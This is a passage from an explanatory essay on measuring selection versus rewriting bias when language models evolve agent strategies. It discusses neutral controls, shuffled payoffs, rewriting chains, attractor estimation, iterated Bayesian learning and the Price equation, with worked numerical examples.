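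The choice of scale also matters, because accuracy can't go above 100% and a population at 94% has little room left to show the effect of selection. The log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of a/(1 − a) for an accuracy of a, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, accuracy rose by 3.28 in the accuracy market and by 1.20 without selection, so the neutral rise is 36% of the market rise, compared with 51% in percentage points. Selection's share of the gain ranges from half to four fifths, depending on the correction.

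A harder problem is that selection changes which prompts Claude rewrites. The neutral runs measure how Claude rewrites typical neutral prompts. In other prompts, Claude may weaken an existing instruction to work carefully or make an instruction to stay silent even stricter. Rewriting bias in the markets could therefore differ from the neutral value in size or even direction, and adjusting for turnover would not correct this. One remedy would be to switch selection off for the final population of a market run and track how accuracy changes. Another would be to use the Price equation to separate the effects of selection and rewriting within a single logged run.

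### A bias that ten runs can miss

The 29-point rise without selection was not statistically significant (corrected p = 0.117), but that doesn't show that Claude's rewriting is unbiased. Pilgrim and colleagues note that accuracy and token use both drifted towards more elaborate answers, and say they can't rule out some bias.

The p-value was 0.039 before correction. The correction multiplies the smallest of the 12 p-values by 12, the next by 11, and so on, so this one was multiplied by 3. This kind of correction protects against false discoveries, but it also makes it more likely that a real bias will be missed, which is the more serious error in a neutral control. In a study with fewer tests, the same rise would have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

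*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a more extreme case from experiments that train language models on random rewards. At one stage of training, scores fell in all eight random-reward runs. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of all eight runs moving in the same direction would be 0.0078, yet the corrected p-value was 1.

Ten runs also provide little statistical power. Suppose rewriting raises accuracy in 80% of runs. A sign test would detect this bias only if at least nine of the ten runs moved in the same direction, which would happen 38% of the time.

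Easier problems, rather than rewriting, may explain part of the rise in the neutral condition. Rounds 1 and 25 used different sets of ten problems, and the set in round 25 may have been easier. This can't explain the differences between conditions in the final round, because all three conditions used the same problems. Those differences are therefore more reliable evidence than changes over time.

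To show that a bias is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a bias would matter, say five points, and then do enough runs to rule out anything larger. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs.

### What chance does to founding lineages

The lineage counts are evidence of selection that does not depend on measuring accuracy or tokens. Chance also eliminates founders, and eliminates more when turnover is higher, so the raw counts in the table are not directly comparable.

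The expected loss follows from tracing ancestry backwards. Each replacement makes one copy and so joins exactly one of the N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs of agents. If the final population descends from A agents at that point, both members of the joined pair are among those A with probability A(A − 1) / (N(N − 1)), in which case the number of ancestors falls by one. Adding up the average waiting times gives the number of random replacements it takes to get from N founders down to a:

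replacements = N(N − 1) × (1/a − 1/N).

For 20 agents, the formula predicts that drift alone will leave ten lineages after 19 replacements and six after about 44. The neutral runs had about 48 replacements each and ended with 6.7 lineages, slightly more than predicted. The accuracy runs had only about 19, so drift alone should have left around ten lineages, but 5.1 survived. The gap between the accuracy market and chance is therefore larger than it appears in the table. The token market had nearly the same turnover as the neutral runs, but only 1.3 lineages survived.

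Reproduction in both markets was therefore far more unequal than under random copying, but this does not prove that the winners had better prompts. Only five agents could become parents at any one time, and in the accuracy market, a new agent that got its first problem right had the same profit per round as an older agent that had never made a mistake. Lineages would disappear quickly under such a rule even if the ranking were pure luck.

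### Shuffling the payoffs

A stricter control removes only the link between an agent's strategy and its payoff. The agents play as usual, and the program calculates their payoffs. It then randomly shuffles these payoffs among the agents before choosing which agents to remove and which to copy. Some agents still leave many copies and others none, but an agent's own strategy no longer affects how many it leaves.

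Selection would be easy to switch off in the donor game. The program could shuffle the twelve average payoffs before ranking the agents and show newcomers the shuffled scores. Six agents would still survive each generation, and the prompts would keep the same form.

A market with bankruptcies needs more care because balances build up over time. Reshuffling payments in every round would even out good and bad luck and shrink the gap between rich and poor agents. The program could instead give each agent another agent's whole payment record. Turnover would still differ from the real market's, since accuracy would probably stay lower without selection and fines would keep bankrupting agents.

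No evolutionary simulation with language-model agents appears to have used shuffled payoffs yet, but researchers have used the same logic for other questions. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a small model trained to imitate language-model agents. As a control, the researchers replaced each agent's recorded reasoning with another agent's from the same date and round, which kept the overall mix of reasoning the same. The small model's one-step prediction score fell by 4.54 points, so the match between an agent and its own reasoning carried useful information, at least for short predictions. When the model had to build on its own earlier predictions, the shuffled version scored slightly higher.

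### Matching births and deaths

In the 1990s, artificial-life researchers found a way to equalise turnover. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents collect resources, trade, fight and reproduce. They gave every run a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same mutation rate. Whenever an Echo agent reproduced or died, a random member of the shadow population did the same, so births and deaths in the two populations matched exactly in number and timing.

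Bedau and colleagues then compared how long genetic variants persisted. When agents interacted often and the resource tax was high, variants in Echo lasted much longer than those in the shadow. When interactions were rare and the tax was low, there was no clear difference, although agents still needed resources to reproduce. So a program can contain a selection rule that has no detectable effect.

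A shadow of the accuracy market would require only a log of how many agents went bankrupt in each round. A second run on the same problems could then remove that many agents at random each round and choose parents at random.

In *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, Rechtsteiner and Bedau tested whether a simpler, constant removal rate is good enough. They simulated "bugs" that search for food along a narrow strip. A neutral model with the average population size and reproduction rate gave almost the same diversity as the run-by-run shadow at every mutation rate. But in a typical run of five million steps, the persistence of variants differed between the two models over the first 500,000 steps, mainly because births and population size were still fluctuating.

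Language-model simulations are so short that they may never get past this early phase. Bankruptcies in the accuracy market probably clustered in the early rounds, before accuracy had risen. Even a constant rate of 0.74 removals per round might therefore be a poor match, so a shadow would be safer.

### Selecting in opposite directions

Breeding experiments often select some populations for more of a trait and others for less. If rewriting shifts the trait by b in both, while selection raises it by s₁ in one and lowers it by s₂ in the other, then

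change under upward selection = b + s₁
change under downward selection = b − s₂
difference = s₁ + s₂.

If two runs select in opposite directions but share the same model bias, subtracting the change in one from the change in the other cancels the bias. The two markets of Pilgrim and colleagues come close to this design, because they pushed accuracy in opposite directions. Accuracy rose by 57 points in one and fell by 27 in the other. If the bias were the same in both, the whole 84-point difference would be due to selection.

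That assumption is doubtful here. If selection had also been equally strong in both markets, the bias would equal the average of the two changes, 15 points, but the neutral runs gave 29. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, but turnover differed too, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the markets differ in two rules and were not meant to isolate a single cause.

A cleaner test would reverse only the selection rule. In the donor game, the program could keep the richest six agents in some runs and the poorest six in others, using the same prompts. If donations rose by the same amount under both rules, selection could hardly be the cause.

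The design works best when it also includes an unselected control. In *Correlated evolution in parental care in females but not males*, the researchers selected animals for high or low rates of repeated mating, and within six generations both sets of lines had clearly moved away from their controls in the intended directions. The fish in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* responded in only one direction. Without a control line, a one-sided response is hard to distinguish from a general trend across all populations. Language-model populations could show a one-sided response too if, for example, the model readily wrote longer prompts but almost never shorter ones.

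Biologists also rely on repetition to tell selection from drift. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* describes three selected and three control lines of wasps over seven generations. The researchers reasoned that drift was unlikely to push all the selected lines the same way. In *Biotic interactions promote local adaptation to soil in plants*, the researchers likewise treated a change seen in only one replicate as a sign of drift, and they kept population size and generation time similar across treatments.

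Consistency across runs is weaker evidence of selection in language models than in wasps. It makes drift a less likely explanation, but a bias in the model's rewriting would also push every run in the same direction. Random mutation is unlikely to shift a wasp trait much in seven generations, while Claude's rewriting may have raised accuracy by 29 points in 25 rounds.

### Random parents and random rewards in related work

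Developers of search systems sometimes switch off selection to find out whether it helps. In these systems, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs or prompts to find a good one. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that a preference for high-scoring parents worked better than random search on a circle-packing problem. *BiomedXPro* (2025), which covers prompts for medical image diagnosis, reports that progress was more erratic with parents chosen at random than with a moderate preference for good ones.

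Selection does not always help. In *EvoOtter* (2026), a system that writes tests to reproduce software bugs, random selection slightly outperformed selection by a language model once the system also combined tests with one another. Selection by a measured score did best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) introduces a method that shows the model a random subset of earlier programs, regardless of their scores. This method still selects to some extent, because it passes on only programs that run without errors.

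These comparisons can't replace a neutral control in a population study, which measures how the average agent changes. The comparisons usually measure the best solution a search finds, and that tends to improve with more attempts even when parents are chosen at random.

Training experiments offer a closer parallel. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic rewards, reports that correct rewards improved the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points on a standard test, and random rewards improved it by 21.4. Researchers still disagree about the reason. The training method may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

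The result of a neutral control may therefore apply only to the model that produced it. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model both to solve the problems and to rewrite the prompts, so their 29-point rise does not show how GPT or Gemini populations would change without selection.

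## Where does repeated rewriting by a model lead on its own?

A neutral control requires a whole population of agents. A researcher who only wants to know in which direction a model's rewriting changes a text can use a rewriting chain, which takes less computation. The model rewrites a text, then rewrites its own version, and so on for tens or hundreds of steps. The program accepts every valid version regardless of quality, and the researcher records how the text changes.

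In a chain of rewrites, each version has exactly one successor, so there is neither selection nor drift. The only randomness comes from the model's sampling of words, and it largely averages out over many chains.

When each new agent has a single parent and copying ignores payoffs, an agent with three rewrites in its ancestry is like a text three steps along a chain, so chains and neutral controls should agree on average. The neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues averaged only 2.5 rewrites per agent. Spreading the same number of rewrites over separate short chains would probably have measured Claude's bias more precisely, because separate chains share no ancestors.

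### 150 chains of small programs

*Mutation Without Variation*, by Can Gurkan, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky, applies the method to programs that steer an agent around a grid. The programs combine a few commands, such as "if" and "while", with sensor checks ("is there a wall ahead?") and actions ("turn left"). At each step, the model received the current program, the permitted commands and a one-line instruction to change the program. If its answer broke the rules, it received the error and tried again.

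Swapping "left" for "right" makes a new program, so a count of distinct programs can exaggerate how much a chain explores. Gurkan and colleagues therefore also recorded each program's structural form, which keeps the arrangement of the commands but replaces every direction with "direction", every action with "action", and so on.

In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rewrote three starting programs under 50 differently worded instructions, which gave 150 chains of 300 steps. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structural forms, so over 93% of the steps in those chains produced a form that had already appeared. The median chain had about ten forms. In most chains, nearly all the new forms appeared in the first 50 to 100 steps.

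For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran chains with a classical mutation operator instead of a language model. The operator picks a random point in the program, deletes everything that branches off from there, and generates a random replacement. With the same starting programs and number of steps, these chains visited about 143 structural forms on average. The programming language therefore allowed much more variety than the model produced.

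Part of the gap may come from the size of the steps. The classical operator sometimes replaces most of a program at once, while many of the model's instructions were to make a small change. Small steps cover less ground even if they have no preferred direction. A random operator limited to changes as small as the model's would be a fairer baseline. The classical operator is also biased, because its depth limit and its way of growing replacements make programs of certain sizes more likely, but researchers know its rules and can calculate or simulate their effect.

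### The wording of the instruction

The instruction had a large effect. The table lists the number of distinct programs in one 300-step chain, followed by the number of structural forms.

| Instruction | Small starting program | Medium starting program | Large starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Produce a revised program containing minor modifications." | 4 / 2 | 11 / 2 | 224 / 4 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 41 / 10 | 50 / 7 | 119 / 4 |
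| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 37 / 3 | 33 / 1 | 224 / 3 |
| "Generate an alternative version of the program with structural changes." | 124 / 47 | 135 / 55 | 133 / 48 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 249 / 142 | 162 / 86 | 278 / 168 |

These numbers would be hard to guess from the wording. Adding "but meaningful" to a request for minor modifications raised the count from 4 programs to 41 with the small starting program, but lowered it from 224 to 119 with the large one. The starting program also matters for some instructions. A large program has many directions and actions to swap, so a model can produce over 200 versions of it while hardly changing its structure.

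Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 chains for each of four of the instructions, using the medium program. Chains with the "exploratory" instruction averaged 140 structural forms, about as many as the classical operator, while those with the "small mutation" instruction averaged 1.7. The repeats were useful because the "exploratory" chains averaged 269 distinct programs, far more than the 162 in the table's single chain.

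A chain is therefore informative about a simulation only if it uses the simulation's exact rewriting instruction. Testing a model with "rewrite this strategy" reveals little about a simulation in which newcomers read "modify this advice to create your own strategy".

### Seven models and two-step cycles

The same four instructions produced very different chains with other models. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as 6 programs and a single structural form in 300 steps. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on visited up to 225 forms, more than the classical operator's average, and in its most varied chain it never produced the same program twice. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored more with reasoning than without.

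Gurkan and colleagues tested seven model settings, and most of them kept returning to the same forms under most instructions. But they ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so small differences between models mean little. They also note that error correction may have added some variety to the output of models that often broke the rules.

Many chains fell into short cycles. In one example, the program changed several times and then alternated between the same two versions for most of the 300 steps. Gurkan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues found the same two-step pattern in repeated paraphrasing of ordinary text. If a researcher measures such a chain only at step 300, the result depends on which of the two versions falls on even steps. Averaging over neighbouring steps avoids this.

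Other chains stayed close to one program for dozens of steps and then jumped to a very different one. A long period of little change is therefore weak evidence that a chain has reached its final state.

These results are mainly about variety, which matters because selection can only spread variants that exist. But a chain that keeps returning to the same ten forms may have no tendency to become more generous or more selfish. To find a bias in a trait like generosity, a researcher has to score that trait and compare chains that start at different levels of it.

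### Estimating where chains are heading

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test where repeated rewriting leads. They had language models pass 20 human-written texts, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments, along chains of 50 steps. In each chain, the model had to either rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The researchers tested six models and ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text.

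Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each trait, Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial.

The slope s measures how much of the initial difference between texts remains. At s = 1, two texts that start ten points apart still differ by ten points at the end. At s = 0, the starting score does not affect the expected final score.

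To find the attractor, suppose that the final text starts another chain of the same length, and that the same line applies again. The score stops changing when the line gives back the value that went in, so that L = I + s × L. Solving for L gives

position of the attractor: L = I / (1 − s)
strength of the attractor: 1 − s.

After k such chains, the expected score is L + sᵏ × (initial − L), which approaches L as k grows if s lies between −1 and 1.

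Suppose a researcher applies this to donation strategies and finds that final donation = 36% + 0.4 × initial donation. The attractor is at 36% / 0.6 = 60%, with a strength of 0.6. A strategy that starts by donating 20% should end at 44%, and one that starts at 90% should end at 72%, so rewriting moves both toward 60%.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor by this definition for every combination of model, task and trait. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased texts and strongest when they continued them, so a model's habits affect the text more when the task gives it more freedom. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it quickly fell to almost zero. Attractor positions varied between models. For instance, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral.

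A single rewrite often predicted the outcome of repeated rewriting poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A researcher who tests only one rewrite from each model could therefore misjudge which model is less biased.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts and strengthened the attraction towards low toxicity. Rewriting bias therefore depends partly on fine-tuning and can differ between versions of the same model.

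### When the straight line misleads

The method gives one attractor for each trait, even if there are two. With both Llama 3 models, positivity scores split into two peaks. Suppose that every text with a score below zero ends at −0.6 and every text above zero ends at +0.6. If the starting scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the fitted line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.9. The formula then gives a weak attractor at 0, although no text ends there. Plotting the final scores against the initial ones would reveal the mistake.

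Measurement error can also make an attractor appear where none exists. A strategy's measured generosity depends on the partners it happens to meet, whereas software gives the same text the same score every time. If half of the variation in measured starting generosity comes from this luck, the fitted slope will be about 0.5 even when rewriting changes nothing on average. The formula would then give an attractor of strength 0.5 at the average starting value. Testing each starting strategy against many partners reduces the problem.

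An attractor's effect also depends on the length of the chain. In the donation example, 40% of the initial gap remained after 50 rewrites. If the gap shrank at a steady rate, each rewrite closed about 1.8% of the remaining gap, and the 2.5 rewrites of an average agent in the neutral market would close about 4.5%. An attractor that dominates a long chain may therefore have little effect in a short simulation. Real chains may change much faster at the start, so a researcher should measure the first few steps directly instead of estimating them from the last one.

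### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a theorem about where some chains of learners end up. They were studying human language, which each generation learns from people who also had to learn it. In their model, each learner observes data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and then produces new data for the next learner.

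A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it calculates the posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so it picks a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% about 70% of the time.

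The theorem states that the probability of finding a learner with hypothesis h approaches P(h) as the chain grows longer. The proof is short. Suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data it produces then have probability P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself. If the chain can also get from any hypothesis to any other, and doesn't cycle with a fixed rhythm, it will reach this distribution from any starting point.

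Take two hypotheses about how one should behave, "generous" and "stingy", with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees a single action by its predecessor, and that action matches the predecessor's hypothesis 90% of the time. After seeing a generous action, the learner gives "generous" a probability of

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973.

After a stingy action, the probability is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308.

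A generous learner produces a generous action 90% of the time and a stingy one 10% of the time, so its successor is stingy with probability 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692 = 0.094. A stingy learner's successor is generous with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, which gives a generous share of

0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 0.8.

If the chain starts with a stingy learner, the probability of a generous one is 37% after one step, 57% after two, 68% after three and 77% after five. Generosity becomes more likely even though no one in the chain earns anything from it.

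Data quality affects only how fast the chain moves. If actions matched hypotheses 99% of the time, the chain would still settle at 80%, but each step would close 6% of the remaining gap instead of 47%. With perfect data, every learner would adopt its predecessor's hypothesis and the chain would never move.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people learned mathematical functions from one another's answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task and found that GPT-4's apparent priors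 were broadly similar to people's.

### Where language models may break the assumptions

In an experiment by Zhu and Griffiths, GPT-4 read the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. A program then used the prediction to simulate ten new flips, and the cycle repeated. Most of these chains moved close to 0% or 100% heads. If a language model's response to a prompt works like Bayesian inference, as Zhu and Griffiths assume, this would mean that GPT-4 expects coins to be extremely biased.

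Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a different explanation, in which the extreme results would come from the procedure and not from any belief about coins. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it has just seen, predicting 70 heads in 100 after 7 in 10. The simulated flips will sometimes give more heads and sometimes fewer, until they happen to come up all heads or all tails. After that, the prediction never changes. This is drift, and under the rule for neutral copying, f(i) = i/N, a chain that starts at 7 heads out of 10 has a 70% chance of ending at all heads.

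Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads to tell the two explanations apart. A chain that settles on a prior should end up with the same distribution from any start, unlike one that only drifts. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start almost exactly as drift predicts. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every start. GPT-4o nearly always ended at 100%, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at 100%. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the reason for its extreme results remains unclear. On the lifespan question, every model they tested gave similar results from all starts.

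Even if a chain reaches the same result from every start, that result may not be the prior. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. In the example above, such learners would become generous after a generous action and stingy after a stingy one, since 0.308 is below one half. The chain would switch with probability 10% in each direction and settle at 50% from any start, even though the prior is 80%. If the prior were 95%, learners would become generous even after a stingy action, and the chain would settle at 100%. If a model nearly always gives its top answer, the chain could therefore hide a moderate bias or exaggerate a strong one.

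Two-step cycles are also a problem, because the theorem requires a chain to move freely among hypotheses. A model that samples its words could in principle leave any cycle, but several hundred steps may be too few to observe this.

It is also unclear what counts as a hypothesis when a model rewrites a strategy. In the coin and lifespan tasks, the model makes an estimate and a separate program generates the next data from it, whereas a rewriting chain contains only the text. Perez and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring where a trait goes, without assuming that the model has a prior. However, their approach gives no reason to expect the same result on a different task.

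The outcome can also change when learners form a population instead of a chain. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, examines the theorem for groups of learners. Suppose that each learner in the example sees one action from each of two randomly chosen members of a large population, but assumes both came from one person. A learner who sees two generous actions becomes almost certain of "generous", while one who sees a mixed pair stays at the prior of 80%. The generous share of the population then settles at about 92% instead of 80%. Newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game read the advice of six survivors at once, so a chain that passes on one strategy at a time could give a wrong estimate of the bias there, even with the right model and instruction.

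### Bias in the region where selection has moved a population

When rewriting pulls strategies toward an attractor, a bias measured without selection may not apply to a population that selection has changed. Suppose again that the attractor for donations is at 60%, and that each rewrite closes a fifth of the gap. Rewriting then adds 8 points to a strategy that donates 20%, but takes 6 points away from one that donates 90%. A researcher who ran chains only from the 20% strategy would conclude that rewriting makes agents more generous. If selection had meanwhile raised a population to 90%, rewriting would make its agents less generous, and subtracting the measured bias would make selection look weaker than it was.

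Selection and rewriting can also cancel each other out. If selection adds 4 points per generation and the model rewrites every strategy once per generation, donations will stop rising at 80%, where rewriting removes 4 points. A flat trend at 80% would hide steady selection, and a chain started at 20% would not reveal it.

The direction can reverse within a single chain. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations, each time on text from the previous generation of the same model. This differs from a rewriting chain because the model's weights change and its prompts do not build on one another. One measure, how closely similarity in sentence structure followed similarity in meaning, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so stopping after three generations would have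 given the wrong direction for the long run.

Guo and colleagues also varied which texts the next generation learned from. Keeping the 70% that conveyed information best in tests prevented the eventual fall, but keeping a random 70% did not. Selection can therefore keep a chain in a region it would otherwise leave. Gurkan and colleagues name how this works when a model rewrites programs as an open question.

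A researcher can partly solve the problem by starting chains from texts that selection has produced. In the simulated market, for example, the researcher could save prompts from several rounds of a run and have Claude rewrite each one many times under the original instruction. Each chain would need only one or two steps, since the aim is to measure the bias at that point, not where a long chain would end. The chains have to start from the saved prompts themselves, because new prompts with the same accuracy may achieve it through different instructions.

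## Can the change in a run be divided into selection and bias?

Neutral controls and rewriting chains both require new runs. If a simulation recorded which agent copied which, a researcher can also divide the change in the finished run into two parts. One part comes from some strategies leaving more copies than others, and the other comes from copies differing from their originals.

*Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) gives the equation for this division. Price applied it to genes, but as part of "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". In one non-biological example, students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and their IQs do not change during it. The equation then gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who pass.

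### The Price equation

Write zᵢ for the trait of agent i, such as its level of cooperation, and wᵢ for the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. Δzᵢ is the average difference between those copies and agent i itself. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here w̄ is the average number of copies per agent, and E is the average over all agents in the old generation. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copies and trait, which is the average of w × z minus w̄ times the average of z. It is positive if agents with high trait values tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

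The equation holds for any game and any language model because it follows from the arithmetic of averages. The new average is the sum of all wᵢ × (zᵢ + Δzᵢ), divided by the total number of copies. If every copy were exact, each Δzᵢ would be zero, and subtracting the old average from the new one would give the first term. The Δzᵢ parts give the second term.

Take four agents with these cooperation levels:

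| Cooperation level | Copies left | Level × copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The average level is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 1. The last column averages 1.4 / 4 = 0.35, so the first term is 0.35 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.15. With exact copying, cooperation would fall from 0.50 to 0.35.

If the model also rewrites every strategy as it is passed on, and each rewrite adds 0.25, the second term is +0.25 and average cooperation rises by 0.10, to 0.60. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that selection favored cooperation, although the most cooperative agent left no copies and the least cooperative left two.

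Price also showed how to read the first term from a graph. If a researcher plots copies against the trait and fits a straight line, the covariance equals the slope of the line times the variance of the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.05 and the slope is −3, so the fitted number of copies falls by 0.3 for every 0.1 of extra cooperation. The first term is zero if the line is flat or if all agents have the same trait value.

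### Computing the terms from a log

A survivor appears in the next generation, so it counts as its own offspring, with a change of zero. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, an agent that went bankrupt has w = 0, a survivor with no rewritten copies has w = 1, and a survivor with two rewritten copies has w = 3. If the last of these solves 60% of problems and its copies solve 70% and 65%, the average change across its three offspring is (0 + 10 + 5) / 3 = 5 percentage points. Every newcomer replaces a bankrupt agent, so w̄ is always 1.

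The calculation covers one round at a time. The sum of a run's 24 first terms and 24 second terms equals the total change from round 1 to round 25.

Biologists have applied the equation to real populations, for instance to divide a change in the toxin resistance of microbial communities into evolutionary, ecological and physiological parts. No one seems to have published such a decomposition for language-model agents yet. The market would be a good first case, because Pilgrim and colleagues tracked the descent of every agent and released their data, including all 1,751 prompts.

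The main work would be measuring accuracy again. The log records only whether each agent got its one problem right in each round, and those same answers decided which agents went bankrupt, so using them as the trait would produce misleading results.

Suppose twenty agents have identical prompts and each solves half of all problems. In one round ten of them happen to be right, and the program replaces the other ten with exact copies of those. The parents scored 100% in that round and the whole population scored 50%, so the first term is +50 points. In the next round the population scores about 50% again, so the second term is about −50 points. Because the prompts were identical and copied exactly, there was no selection for accuracy and no rewriting bias against it, even though the two terms make both look strong.

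The remedy is to test every saved prompt on a fixed set of problems that had no influence on payoffs. With 50 problems per prompt, that would take 87,550 answers, nearly six times as many as in the original experiment. The saved prompts should still behave as they did, since Pilgrim and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will not change during its lifetime.

### When a newcomer has six parents

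In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, each newcomer reads the advice of all six survivors. The simplest convention is to credit each survivor with a sixth of every newcomer. Each survivor then has w = 2, one for itself and six sixths for the newcomers, and the equation becomes

change = (survivors' average − old average) + ½ × (newcomers' average − survivors' average).

If the discarded agents donated 48% of their holdings, the survivors 52% and the newcomers 58%, the first term would be 2 percentage points and the second would be 3. For their best runs, Vallinder and Hughes compared survivors with discarded agents and newcomers with survivors, which is close to a Price decomposition, although they didn't use the equation.

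Equal shares may be wrong, though. If newcomers mostly imitate the most generous survivor, equal shares count the resulting rise in generosity as an effect of rewriting, when it comes from the choice of whom to copy. A researcher could instead assign shares by how closely a newcomer's text resembles each survivor's, but two strategies may resemble each other only because the same model wrote both.

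The second term also includes changes in behaviour that come from meeting new partners, even in survivors whose text has not changed. Testing all strategies against the same fixed set of partners would keep these changes out of the rewriting term.

### How large a first term chance can produce

The first term is often called the selection term, but the equation gives the same result whether an agent left more copies because it earned more or because it was lucky. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, random replacement alone eliminated two thirds of the founding lineages. Any trait that differed between the lucky and unlucky lineages would have covaried with the number of copies.

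If the agents' accuracies have a standard deviation of 30 points, replacing 2 of 20 agents at random typically gives a first term of about 3 points per round, in either direction. These random steps typically add up to a shift of about 15 points over a whole run. Averaging over more runs reduces the error, but with ten runs it is still about 5 points.

A researcher can also check a single generation by shuffling the copy counts among the agents and recalculating the first term each time, which needs no new model output. For the four agents above, there are twelve ways to decide which agent leaves two copies and which leaves none. Only one of them gives −0.15, and none gives a lower value. Chance alone would therefore produce the lowest possible value about 8% of the time, so one generation of four agents cannot provide strong evidence of selection.

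Shuffling assumes that agents' prospects differed only because of their strategies. In the accuracy market, even an agent that is always wrong can't go bankrupt before its third round, so a fair shuffle there would exchange copy counts only among agents of the same age.

### The first term and the effect of selection

Even without chance, the first term does not generally equal the effect of selection that a neutral control measures, because rewriting may change some parents more than others and selection determines which parents the model rewrites.

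Suppose that, instead of adding 0.25 every time, each rewrite moves a strategy halfway to an attractor at 0.9.

| Parent's cooperation | Change when rewritten | Copies with selection | Copies without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.35 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | 0 | 1 |

With selection, the first term is still −0.15 and the second is +0.275, so cooperation rises by 0.125. Without selection, it rises by 0.20. Selection therefore changes the next generation by the difference, −0.075, which is half of the first term. Selection favoured uncooperative parents, but the model moved their copies further towards the attractor, which cancelled the other half. Breeders correct for the same problem by multiplying the advantage of the chosen parents by the trait's heritability, the share of that advantage that offspring inherit.

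The gap can grow over a long run. In the earlier example, selection adds 4 points to donations per generation and rewriting removes 4, so donations stay at 80%. The Price equation usefully shows both forces behind this flat trend. But its first terms add up to 40 points after ten generations and 80 after twenty. A population without selection would settle at 60%, so the effect of selection is never more than 20 points.

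To connect the two measures, a researcher can split the second term again:

E(w × Δz) / w̄ = average Δz + Cov(w, Δz) / w̄.

The average Δz, 0.20 in the example, is how much rewriting would change the population if every agent left one copy. The remaining 0.075 is there because selection favoured parents that rewriting changes more.

The log contains no rewrites of agents that left no copies. The researcher can have the model rewrite those agents' saved strategies now, with the original instruction. Fitting a line to the changes in the log needs no new model calls but is riskier. The three parents that left copies fit the line Δz = 0.45 − 0.5z exactly, and the line gives the correct change of +0.05 for the fourth. With real data, the missing parents often have the most extreme traits, where a line is least reliable.

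### Correlated traits and choosy models

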